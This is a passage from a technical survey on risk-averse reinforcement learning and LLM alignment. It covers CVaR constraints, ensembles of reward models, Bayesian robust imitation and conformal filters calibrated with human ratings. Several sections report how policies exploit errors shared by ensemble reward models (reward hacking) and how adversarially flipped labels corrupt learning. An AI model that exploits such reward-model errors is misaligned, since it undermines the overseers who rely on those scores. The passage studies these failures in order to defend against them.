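When $L = 0$, the constraint $G \ge \kappa$ guarantees that the spectral risk falls by at least $\kappa$. But the constraint doesn't limit $L$. Suppose the reference policy's answers all have a learned cost of 0, while the new policy's answers have a learned cost of −12 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. With CVaR weights at $\alpha = 0.1$, $G$ is 10.8, which meets a target of $\kappa = 10$, but $L$ is 100, so the CVaR rises from 0 to 89.2. Chittepu and colleagues state the condition $L = 0$ and report that $L$ typically approaches zero as training converges. An operator who relies on the guarantee would have to measure $L$ as well.

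They tested seven sets of weights on a model with 3 billion parameters, using $\kappa = 10$ and a tail mass of 0.1 for VaR and CVaR. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The second column below gives the share of answers to BeaverTails test prompts that this cost model judged safe. The others give the results against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, where GPT-4o-mini decided which of two answers was less harmful:

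| Policy | Judged safe | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
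| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

As one would expect, RAD with CVaR weights had a lower learned CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost and lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. On HarmBench, its lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. RAD with power weights, which rise smoothly towards the worst outcomes, has a more convincing lead of about 10 points. A count of wins shows which policy is less harmful more often, but not how bad its worst answers are.

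The shares judged safe also depend on the cost model's zero point. Chittepu and colleagues write that they followed the Safe RLHF procedure but also that they used the standard Bradley–Terry objective. If they left out the safety labels, the zero point would be arbitrary.

RAD's guarantee concerns the learned cost, not the harm that people would see, and the theorems about the adjustable model likewise concern the learned reward. Extending RAD's guarantee to the true cost requires subtracting the possible error for both policies. By the earlier bound, a mean error of 0.5 per answer can shift the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ by 5. If the shifts go in opposite directions for the two policies, they cancel the whole guaranteed improvement of 10. A separate problem is that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even its average constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback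 with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by adding a statistical test on held-out data. The test protects against an unlucky sample, but it still uses the learned cost unless someone corrects it with human labels.

### When some labels are false

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do prove a guarantee for the true reward, assuming that people's choices follow it. An agent runs $K$ episodes, and after each one a person says whether it or a fixed reference episode is better. The reference serves as a common zero point, so there are no separate constants. An adversary sees each answer and may flip it, up to $F$ times in total.

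Regret is the difference between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent used, added up over all episodes. Ni and Lai assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{m}\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{F}{\alpha}\right),$$

leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Here $m$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. For the logistic curve, the slope is about 0.2 at a difference of 1 and 0.0009 at a difference of 7. Near-unanimous comparisons again carry little information about size.

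The method limits the damage from flips by giving less weight to comparisons about unfamiliar kinds of episode, where a single false answer could move the estimate furthest. It sets each weight before receiving the answer. It then finds all the rewards that fit the weighted answers reasonably well, allowing for $F$ flips, and chooses the policy with the highest CVaR under the most favourable of them.

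The two powers of $\alpha$ come from the reweighting form. In episode $k$, let $q_k$ be the adversarial factor on what happened and $w_k$ the remaining uncertainty about its reward. The regret is then roughly the sum of $q_k w_k$. The factors can be as large as $1/\alpha$, but they average 1, so their sum is about $K$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_k q_k w_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k q_k}\,\sqrt{\sum_k q_k w_k^2} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

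Every honest comparison reduces the uncertainty about similar episodes, so the last sum grows only logarithmically with $K$. Ordinary error is therefore multiplied by only $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The proof can't use this averaging for the comparisons with reduced weight. The false answers might all concern episodes in the tail, where each error is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, so the bound has to include the full factor of $1/\alpha$.

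At $\alpha = 0.01$, the factors are 10 and 100. With 10,000 episodes and 10 flipped labels, the two terms in the bracket are:

| Source of error | α = 1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, √(K/α) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flipped labels, F/α | 10 | 1,000 |

For the mean, ten false labels add only a tenth to the ordinary error. For the worst 1%, they double it, although they make up only 0.1% of the labels. More data don't help if the share of false labels stays the same. With a million episodes, the ordinary error per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the error from flips stays at 0.1. (These are upper bounds, and Ni and Lai don't show that no method could do better.)

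Learning the transition probabilities adds a term with the full factor $1/\alpha$ even when everyone labels honestly. If an episode has a reward of 0 with probability $p \le \alpha$ and 1 otherwise, its CVaR is $1 - p/\alpha$, so an error of 0.001 in $p$ changes the CVaR by 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial problem with nine possible policies and four outcomes, at $\alpha = 0.2$. Over 6,000 episodes with 20 flips, they compared it with a version that gives every comparison the same weight. The ranges cover the average regret under four kinds of attack:

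| Setting | Weighted comparisons | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Unknown transition probabilities | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

With known probabilities, the weighted version won all ten trials under every attack. A third version, which made no allowance for flips, sometimes had lower regret than either because it did less to guard against them. But its confidence set, which is supposed to contain the true reward, did not contain it in two of ten trials with 60 flips and in all ten with 80. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the two factors are only 2.2 and 5, so the experiment hardly tests how the method would behave on a small tail.

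The bound requires an upper limit on the number of flips, which an operator would have to guess. It also counts an answer as false only if it differs from what the person thought. If most people overlook a certain kind of harm, their answers are honest and don't count as flips, so the "true" reward that the method recovers leaves the harm out.

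## Should caution apply to unlucky outcomes or to doubt about the cost?

Human judgements often fit more than one cost function. An operator then faces both outcome randomness (often called aleatoric uncertainty), the bad luck that remains even when the cost function is known, and cost uncertainty (often called epistemic uncertainty), doubt about which function is the true one. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses simulation to separate two similar kinds of uncertainty. When a policy runs many times in a single model, its results vary by chance, whereas differences in its average result across several models that fit the data come from doubt about the model.

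Suppose two cost hypotheses fit the data, a lenient one with probability 90% and a strict one with probability 10%. Action A uses an unreliable tool that, under both hypotheses, causes a harm of cost 100 one time in ten. Action B shares a customer's details with a partner company, which always has a cost of 0 under the lenient hypothesis and 60 under the strict one.

| Criterion at α = 0.1 | Action A | Action B | Choice |
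|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10 | 6 | B |
| CVaR over hypotheses of the expected cost | 10 | 60 | A |
| CVaR over outcomes of the averaged cost | 100 | 6 | B |
| CVaR over both, pooled | 100 | 60 | B |

CVaR over hypotheses averages out luck before taking the tail, so A's one-in-ten chance of costing 100 counts as a certain cost of 10. It protects against a cost function that is wrong in the same way every time. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue for this criterion in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to doubt about both transition probabilities and rewards.

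CVaR over outcomes averages the hypotheses first, which turns a 10% chance that B always costs 60 into a certain cost of 6. It therefore protects only against bad luck. Developers end up with this criterion when they fit a single cost model and apply a standard risk-averse method to it. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, warn that such methods may fail where the model has the least information.

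Pooling puts every combination of hypothesis and outcome into one distribution and takes its CVaR. The pooled CVaR is never lower than either of the other two, because one of those first averages over hypotheses and the other first averages over outcomes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, argue for pooling because a bad result can come from the two sources combined. Their example is a taxi that is late because of both unknown traffic conditions and unlucky traffic lights.

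In the reweighting form, the adversary can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by one factor and the probability of an outcome by another, as long as the product doesn't exceed $1/\alpha$. When that limit is 10, it applies the whole factor to the outcome for A and to the strict hypothesis for B. Suppose a third action costs 1,000 with probability 0.1, but only under the strict hypothesis. Its pooled CVaR is 100. Taking CVaR over outcomes and then again over hypotheses would let the adversary apply the factor of 10 twice, and the result would be 1,000, as with nested CVaR.

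### One request or a thousand

The right choice depends on how often the operator will take the action. A's bad luck averages out over many requests, but if the strict hypothesis is true, B costs 60 on all of them. This table shows the pooled CVaR of the average cost per request:

| Number of requests | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 60 |
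| 1,000 | 11.7 | 60 |

Pooling favours B for a single request and A for two or more. As the number of requests grows, the pooled CVaR approaches the CVaR over hypotheses, which is 10 for A. For a widely used system, where one cost model affects millions of decisions, caution should therefore apply mostly to doubt about the cost. This reasoning assumes that only the total harm matters. If a single request could cause an intolerable harm, an average over requests would hide it.

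A simulation has to draw the hypothesis once for the whole deployment. If it draws a new one for each request, the doubt averages out just as luck does, and B's CVaR over 1,000 requests would be about 7 instead of 60.

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) train an ensemble of models on a fixed set of past data and let a risk-averse agent plan with all of them. They average the models at each step, but they also apply the risk measure at each step. The models disagree far from the data, which makes results there more variable, so the agent avoids those regions without a separate rule. If the variation from luck and the variation from disagreement are both normally distributed, their variances add. A standard deviation of 3 from luck and 4 from disagreement gives 5 in total, and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 8.8 above the mean.

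Data can remove doubt about the cost but not the chance of an unlucky outcome, and pooling hides this practical difference. In the example, a single reliable judgement of B's true cost would be enough for the operator to choose B if it is harmless and A if it is not. A's tool would still fail one time in ten, however much data the operator had.

### CVaR over a posterior of costs

BROIL, a method from Brown and colleagues, uses Bayesian inference to find which reward functions would make a given set of demonstrations likely. It produces a posterior in the form of sampled reward functions with probabilities. In terms of costs, let $c_i$ be the $i$-th sampled cost function and $p_i$ its probability.

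To find the best policy, BROIL describes each policy by its occupancy $u(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected cost under hypothesis $i$ is then a simple sum, $c_i \cdot u = \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,u(s,a)$. With the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR, the problem becomes

$$\min_{u \ge 0,\; t}\ \ \lambda \sum_i p_i\,(c_i\cdot u) + (1-\lambda)\Big[t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,(c_i\cdot u - t)_+\Big],$$

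subject to the condition that the policy enters and leaves each state equally often:

$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s,a).$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Replacing each $(c_i\cdot u - t)_+$ with a variable $z_i$ that must be at least 0 and at least $c_i\cdot u - t$ makes the problem a linear program, which standard software can solve. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $u(s,a)/\sum_{a'}u(s,a')$.

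The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the mean and the tail. In the two-action example, A scores 10 whatever $\lambda$ is, and B scores $60 - 54\lambda$. BROIL therefore chooses B only when $\lambda$ is above 0.93, which means the operator cares almost entirely about the mean.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems. In one, a factory decides whether to replace the parts of an ageing machine or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this chance grows with age. With 2,000 sampled cost functions and $\alpha = 0.01$, the policy for $\lambda = 1$ never replaced the parts. The policy for $\lambda = 0$ always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ made the mean slightly worse and CVaR much better.

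In the other problem, an agent crosses a grid of white and red cells after seeing one demonstration, which stays on white and so doesn't show how bad red is. The policy that minimised the mean took a shortcut through red. The policy that minimised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ still crossed one red cell, because white cells also have a high cost under some hypotheses, which makes a long detour risky.

Brown and colleagues also offer a version that measures each policy's cost relative to the demonstrator's. With $\lambda$ near 0, this version avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never gone there. Subtracting the demonstrator's cost also removes any constant that a hypothesis adds to the cost of every step, so the free zero point from the previous section doesn't affect the result. The drawback is that a harm adds nothing to a policy's relative cost if the demonstrator commits it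 equally often.

BROIL did better on mean and CVaR than two older methods, one that ignores risk and one that assumes the worst case. But Brown and colleagues calculated these scores from the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the comparison doesn't test whether the posterior was accurate. They state that the method does not guarantee safety.

### Larger problems

The linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats these steps:

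1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same recordings under every cost hypothesis.
3. Find the threshold $t$, which only requires trying the policy's average cost under each hypothesis.
4. Adjust the policy to lower a weighted sum of the costs, where hypothesis $i$ has weight $p_i\big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha}\big)$ if it is in the tail and $p_i\lambda$ otherwise.

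The extra hypotheses require more computation but no more experience in the real environment. With few hypotheses, the tail weights can be too large, because a hypothesis at the threshold counts in full even if only part of its probability belongs in the tail. At $\alpha = 0.05$, one with probability 0.2 gets four times its proper weight. The method also became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy for $\lambda = 0$ had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the policy for $\lambda = 0.2$. Javed and colleagues also tried a smoother risk measure and got similar results.

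In that task, a robot can take a shortcut across rough ground. The shortcut saves 50 with probability 0.4, saves 40 with probability 0.3, makes no difference with probability 0.2, and costs 40 or 500 with probability 0.05 each. It saves 5 on average, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is a cost of 270. As $\lambda$ fell, the robot went from driving straight through to avoiding the area almost entirely.

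A harder test gave a robot only three comparisons between demonstrations, which were meant to teach it to collect rubbish in a white area and keep out of the grey area around it. In this table, the method that copies demonstrations saw only the better one of each pair, while the other three learned from the comparisons:

| Method | Pieces collected | Steps in the grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |
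| Fit one reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Use the mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The third method used the same kind of posterior as PG-BROIL, so the gain came from how PG-BROIL used it. The mean reward function gave about as much reward for standing on white as for picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to work. Under many individual hypotheses, however, white was bad, so a robot that hedges against them can't rely on standing still. The comparison is somewhat biased towards PG-BROIL, because Javed and colleagues reported its result for the best value of $\lambda$.

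In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target without crossing a region that never appeared in the demonstrations. The arm spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region with PG-BROIL, compared with 13.5 when using the mean of the posterior. The region was good under some hypotheses and bad under others, so the cautious policy mostly avoided it. But the researchers had listed the region among the features that a reward function could depend on. Otherwise, no hypothesis could have given it a cost.

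### Treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use CVaR for unlucky outcomes and a different technique for doubt about the cost. Their method, UAICRL, assumes that the reward is known and that experts obey some unstated constraint. A network estimates the probability that an action is permissible, and the learned cost is 1 minus this probability. UAICRL alternates between training a policy with a limit on the CVaR of its total cost and updating the network to raise the estimated probabilities for the experts' actions and lower them for the policy's.

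To measure doubt about the cost, Xu and Liu switch off random parts of the network, which gives $M$ slightly different copies. For a sequence of actions, let $q_m$ be copy $m$'s probability that it is permissible, $\bar q$ the average, and $H$ the entropy, which is largest for a probability of one half. The measure is

$$I = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M H(q_m).$$

If one copy gives a probability of 1 that a sequence is permissible and another gives 0, $I$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If both give one half, $I$ is 0, because their probabilities are the same. To reduce $I$, UAICRL generates artificial sequences that resemble those of the experts or of the policy, labels them accordingly and adds them to the training data.

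On three small grids where 1% of moves were random, UAICRL broke the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs. The best of four alternatives on each grid broke it in 33%, 19% and 45%. Xu and Liu also gave the policy the true constraint, so the only remaining uncertainty was luck in the outcomes. In most cases, using CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ led to fewer violations than using the mean, although it sometimes made the policy too cautious to earn much reward.

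UAICRL is meant to remove the doubt, whereas BROIL hedges against it. Any doubt that remains after training has no effect on UAICRL's CVaR limit, because the limit uses a single learned cost. If the network learned a cost of 6 for action B, the policy would treat B as safe. The artificial sequences can smooth the network's estimates, but they add no new evidence about what is harmful because their labels come from the existing data.

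### Distortion measures over models

Is being risk-averse about models the same as preparing for a worst case? Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is, for doubt about transition probabilities. They start from a distribution $\mu$ over possible transition models and apply a coherent distortion measure $\rho$ to it at every step:

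$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{P\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

Luck within each model affects the total only through the expectation. Because $\rho$ is coherent, it equals the highest expected value over a set of reweightings of $\mu$. Applying this at each step, the total equals the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by reweighting the models separately for every state and action. For CVaR, the adversary can raise a model's probability by at most a factor of $1/\alpha$.

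The method avoids training an adversary. It takes one observed transition, makes five versions by changing each coordinate of the movement by up to 20%, and sorts them from highest to lowest predicted cost. It then averages their predicted costs with weights $g(i/5) - g((i-1)/5)$. For the Wang transform with $\eta = 0.75$, which Queeney and Benosman used, the weights are 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06.

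They trained policies for five simulated robot tasks and tested them in altered environments. The policies met the safety budget in 80% of tests, compared with 51% for ordinary safe reinforcement learning. A version that took the plain mean over the five model variants reached 74%. Most of the gain therefore came from considering several models, and the remaining six points came from weighting the worse ones more heavily.

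Queeney and Benosman take the cost function as known. If the doubt concerns the cost instead, $\rho$ moves to the other term:

$$Q(s,a) = \rho_{c\sim\mu}\big(c(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

This is easier to compute because one can replace every cost with its pessimistic value and then train as usual. The adversary also can't multiply probabilities from step to step, as it can with nested CVaR, because the cost doesn't affect where the agent goes next.

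The drawback is that the adversary may use a different hypothesis at every step, although only one can be true. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, the first step of a task costs 10 and the second costs nothing, and under the other these costs are swapped. The task costs 10 either way, but adding up the CVaR of each step at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 20. Because CVaR is subadditive, this error is always on the side of caution. BROIL avoids it by scoring each hypothesis on the whole task.

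### Combining the scores of an ensemble

For language models, developers rarely have a proper posterior. They can train several reward models and combine their scores, instead of training one model further to make it pessimistic. Three common rules are taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

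In terms of costs, let $p$ be the distribution of the ensemble's scores for one response. An adversary may replace it with any distribution $q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The response's pessimistic cost is

$$\max_q\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[c] - \beta\,D(q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, define $q^*$ as $p$ with each probability multiplied by $e^{c/\beta}$ and divided by the total, $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{c/\beta}]$. Writing out the divergence from $q^*$ shows that

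$$\mathbb{E}_q[c] - \beta\,D(q\,\|\,p) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last term is never positive and vanishes at $q = q^*$, so the maximum is

$$\beta\,\ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{c/\beta}\big],$$

which is the entropic risk measure. When $\beta$ is very large, any change is too expensive for the adversary and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the adversary moves all the probability to the highest cost, which is the lowest reward. In between, a series expansion gives

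$$\text{mean} + \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} + \dots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the scores are. Stopping after the variance gives the third rule, which is exact for a normal distribution.

Safety scores are often lopsided. Suppose ten models score action B, nine of them at 0 and one at 60, so that the mean is 6 and the variance is 324:

| β | Entropic formula | Mean plus variance/(2β) |
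|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 14.8 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 60 |
| 1 | 57.7 | 168 |

At moderate settings the variance rule is not cautious enough, and at $\beta = 1$ it gives a cost almost three times higher than any model's estimate. Hahami and colleagues point out this overshoot but still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few models aren't enough to estimate the later terms. With five models, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%.

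They suggest CVaR for scores with heavy tails. CVaR limits how much the adversary can raise each model's weight instead of penalizing the change, so it never exceeds the highest score. In the example it is 60 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 at $\alpha = 0.3$. How cautious CVaR is also doesn't depend on the unit of cost. With the entropic formula, measuring costs in units a tenth the size has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, which would raise the score from 14.8 to 53.1 in the original units. However, CVaR over an ensemble can't isolate a part of the tail smaller than one model, so with five models every $\alpha$ of 0.2 or less gives the highest cost.

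### Hazards that no hypothesis contains

The most serious objection to every method so far that reweights hypotheses is that, as with outcomes, multiplying can't raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. If every cost function in the posterior gives a harm a cost of 0, then the mean, the CVaR and the worst case over the posterior also give it a cost of 0.

Löhr and colleagues showed the same failure with a probability. A simulated car could take a long safe road or a short one through three hazardous cells, where it crashed in about 27% of drives. The car planned from a fixed record with only a few observations of each hazardous cell. If the record showed no crash, the estimated crash probability was 0, and a planner that minimised CVaR took the short road, as did one that minimised the mean.

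An ensemble in effect gives the true cost zero probability when all its members share the same error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

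Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error. As in the two-worlds argument, a response that every model scores at 0 may really cost 0, or it may cost 50 with every model 50 too low. The models agree either way, so a penalty on disagreement has nothing to penalise. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If the errors of $J$ models have an average correlation of $r$, they reduce the variance of the mean only as much as

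$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}$$

independent models would. At $r = 0.5$, ten models are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98.

One reply is to use a wider prior, which gives unlikely harms some probability from the start. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how this can help when one of several theories of the world is correct. The highest estimate of harm from these theories can't be lower than the correct theory's, whereas a majority vote could overrule the correct theory. Since relying on the highest estimate would let an absurd theory block an action, they instead pick the theory for which the posterior probability times the predicted probability of harm is highest. They prove that, with enough independent data, its prediction is at least the true probability of harm.

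The proof requires the true theory to have nonzero prior probability. If it has none, the posterior concentrates on the theories that fit the data best, and these may all be wrong about a harm that barely appears in the data.

A wide prior makes decisions depend on numbers that nobody can justify. Suppose A might have a hidden side effect that costs 10,000 every time. If this hypothesis has probability $w$, taken from the lenient hypothesis, A's CVaR over hypotheses at $\alpha = 0.1$ is $10 + 99{,}900\,w$. When $w$ is one in 10,000, A's CVaR is about 20, and A is still a better choice than B, whose CVaR is 60. When $w$ is one in 1,000, A's CVaR rises to about 110, and B is better. If the labels can't show the side effect, no amount of data can determine which probability is right. Giving every action the same chance of a hidden cost doesn't help either, because it raises all the scores by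 about the same amount.

**Worst-case sets.** Another approach is to assign no probabilities to the hypotheses and guard against every one that the data don't rule out. Löhr and colleagues keep every crash probability that makes the record at least some fixed fraction as likely as the best estimate does. With a fraction of 5% and $k$ observations without a crash, the highest probability in this set is about $3/k$, which is the rule of three again. A planner that minimised CVaR under the worst probability in the set never crashed, however short the record was.

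The same idea works for a learned cost. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) describes an algorithm that puts a band around an unknown function. If the true cost of every outcome lies between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $h$, then by monotonicity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(l) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h).$$

If the model behind the band is wrong, the true cost may lie outside it, and the limits guarantee nothing. A set therefore protects only against a bad estimate of a harm that somebody has thought of. Löhr and colleagues' planner, for example, accounted for the possibility of crashes and used a known cost for them.

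A set also doesn't reflect how unlikely each hypothesis is. B would still score 60 if the strict hypothesis had a probability of one in a million, as long as that hypothesis stayed in the set. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava.

**Deferring to people.** A system can also hand a request over to a person when it is unsure. If handing over costs 20, an operator who uses the pooled CVaR for a single request would prefer it to both A and B. But a system that hands over when its models disagree won't do so when they all make the same error. To catch those cases, it needs a different trigger, such as how unfamiliar the request is.

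Löhr and colleagues' method for image classification provides one. It widens the set of plausible predictions when few training examples resemble the new input, even when models agree. As the researchers corrupted images of blood cells more heavily, accuracy fell and these sets grew much larger, while the sets from older methods barely grew. The method also ranked a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one 93–98% of the time, compared with 91–97% for the best alternatives.

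Unfamiliar requests are often harmless, though, and dangerous requests can look ordinary. Deferring even 1% of messages to human reviewers would also require 25 million decisions a day at ChatGPT's reported volume. And if the reviewers overlook the same harm as the people who labelled the training data, they will approve it too.

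## How can the amount of caution be calibrated?

Pessimistic ensembles, worst-case sets and deferral can make a system as cautious as an operator likes, so the operator has to decide how much caution is enough. Caution is calibrated if the true tail risk stays under its limit with a stated probability, and not by far more than necessary. For a CVaR budget $d$ and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the first half of this is

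$$P\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability refers to the luck of the calibration sample. A system that refuses every request also meets this condition, which is why the second half matters.

Some margin below the risk budget is unavoidable. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) points out that optimisation tends to push a decision to the edge of its constraint. If the constraint uses a plain estimate of the risk, that estimate ends up equal to the budget, and with symmetric errors the true risk exceeds the budget about half the time.

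### Calibrating a filter with human ratings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and put a filter behind it. The filter uses a machine score, for instance from a toxicity classifier, and human ratings determine how strict it has to be:

1. Draw $n$ prompts from those the system will meet, and sample a set of candidate answers to each.
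2. Score every candidate by machine and have people rate it.
3. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, keep the candidates with a machine score below $\lambda$. The cost of the prompt is the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none is left and the system declines to answer.
4. Compute the CVaR of these $n$ costs, or another distortion measure, and add an allowance for sampling error. At 95% confidence this is 1.645 standard errors.
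5. Raise $\lambda$ from its strictest value for as long as this upper bound stays within $d$, and use the last value that passes.

The guarantee holds however bad the machine score is, even if it ranks the most harmful answers as the safest. Raising $\lambda$ can only add answers, so it never lowers the worst human rating. Let $\lambda^*$ be the threshold at which the true risk equals $d$. The method can choose a laxer threshold only if the upper bound at $\lambda^*$ is too low, which happens 5% of the time. Trying many thresholds therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas picking the best of ten versions of a system would.

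A bad score leads to more refusals. In the running example, a budget of 1 at $\alpha = 0.01$ means removing 90% of harms. With one candidate per request, this requires refusing at most one request in 10,000 if the score is perfect, but 90% of all requests if the score is unrelated to harm.

The operator can also sample again instead of refusing. The expected number of samples is the average over prompts of $1/P(\text{score} < \lambda)$, so a few difficult prompts can account for most of it. If nine answers in ten pass on 99% of prompts, but only one in 1,000 passes on the rest, the average is about 11 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until an answer passes, but their guarantee doesn't cover this. Calibration gives a prompt a cost of 0 when none of its candidates passes, whereas a system that keeps sampling would eventually give that prompt an answer that the ratings don't cover.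 To stay within the guarantee, the system has to stop after as many candidates as each prompt had in calibration.

Taking the worst of many candidate answers also makes the method more cautious. If each answer has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of harm, a set of 32 contains a harmful answer for about one prompt in 313. Before any filtering, the method would measure a CVaR of about 320, although a user who sees one answer faces a CVaR of 10. In return, the operator can show users any retained answer, such as the most helpful one, without recalibrating.

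### Tests with simulated raters

Chen and colleagues used 10,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and up to 32 answers to each from Llama 2 7B. They set the threshold on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The toxicity classifier Detoxify supplied the "human" ratings in place of people, and versions of it retrained on skewed data supplied the machine scores. The rank correlations between the "human" ratings and the machine scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

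The CVaR targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, at tail masses of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. For comparison, dropping the worst 10% of ratings would have lowered CVaR to about 0.36, and dropping the worst 20% to about 0.14. The method kept CVaR under the target throughout, and better machine scores reduced the number of samples it needed. Two alternative bounds also met the targets but were more cautious, increasingly so as the tail shrank.

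The theory assumes independent prompts from the deployment distribution, bounded ratings and a machine score that was fixed before calibration. It also assumes that costs have a continuous distribution, and its main theorem holds only in the limit of many prompts. These last two conditions make the bound unreliable when harms are rare. If 10,000 rated requests contain no harm, which happens 37% of the time in the running example, all the ratings are 0 and so is their standard error. The supposed 95% upper bound is then 0, which is within any budget.

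### How many ratings a guarantee needs

One of the alternative bounds is valid for any sample size. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, the share of sampled costs below any level is, with probability $1-\delta$, within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true share, at all levels at once. To be safe, one assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes really has the maximum cost $M$. The upper bound is then

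$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,M + \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}.$$

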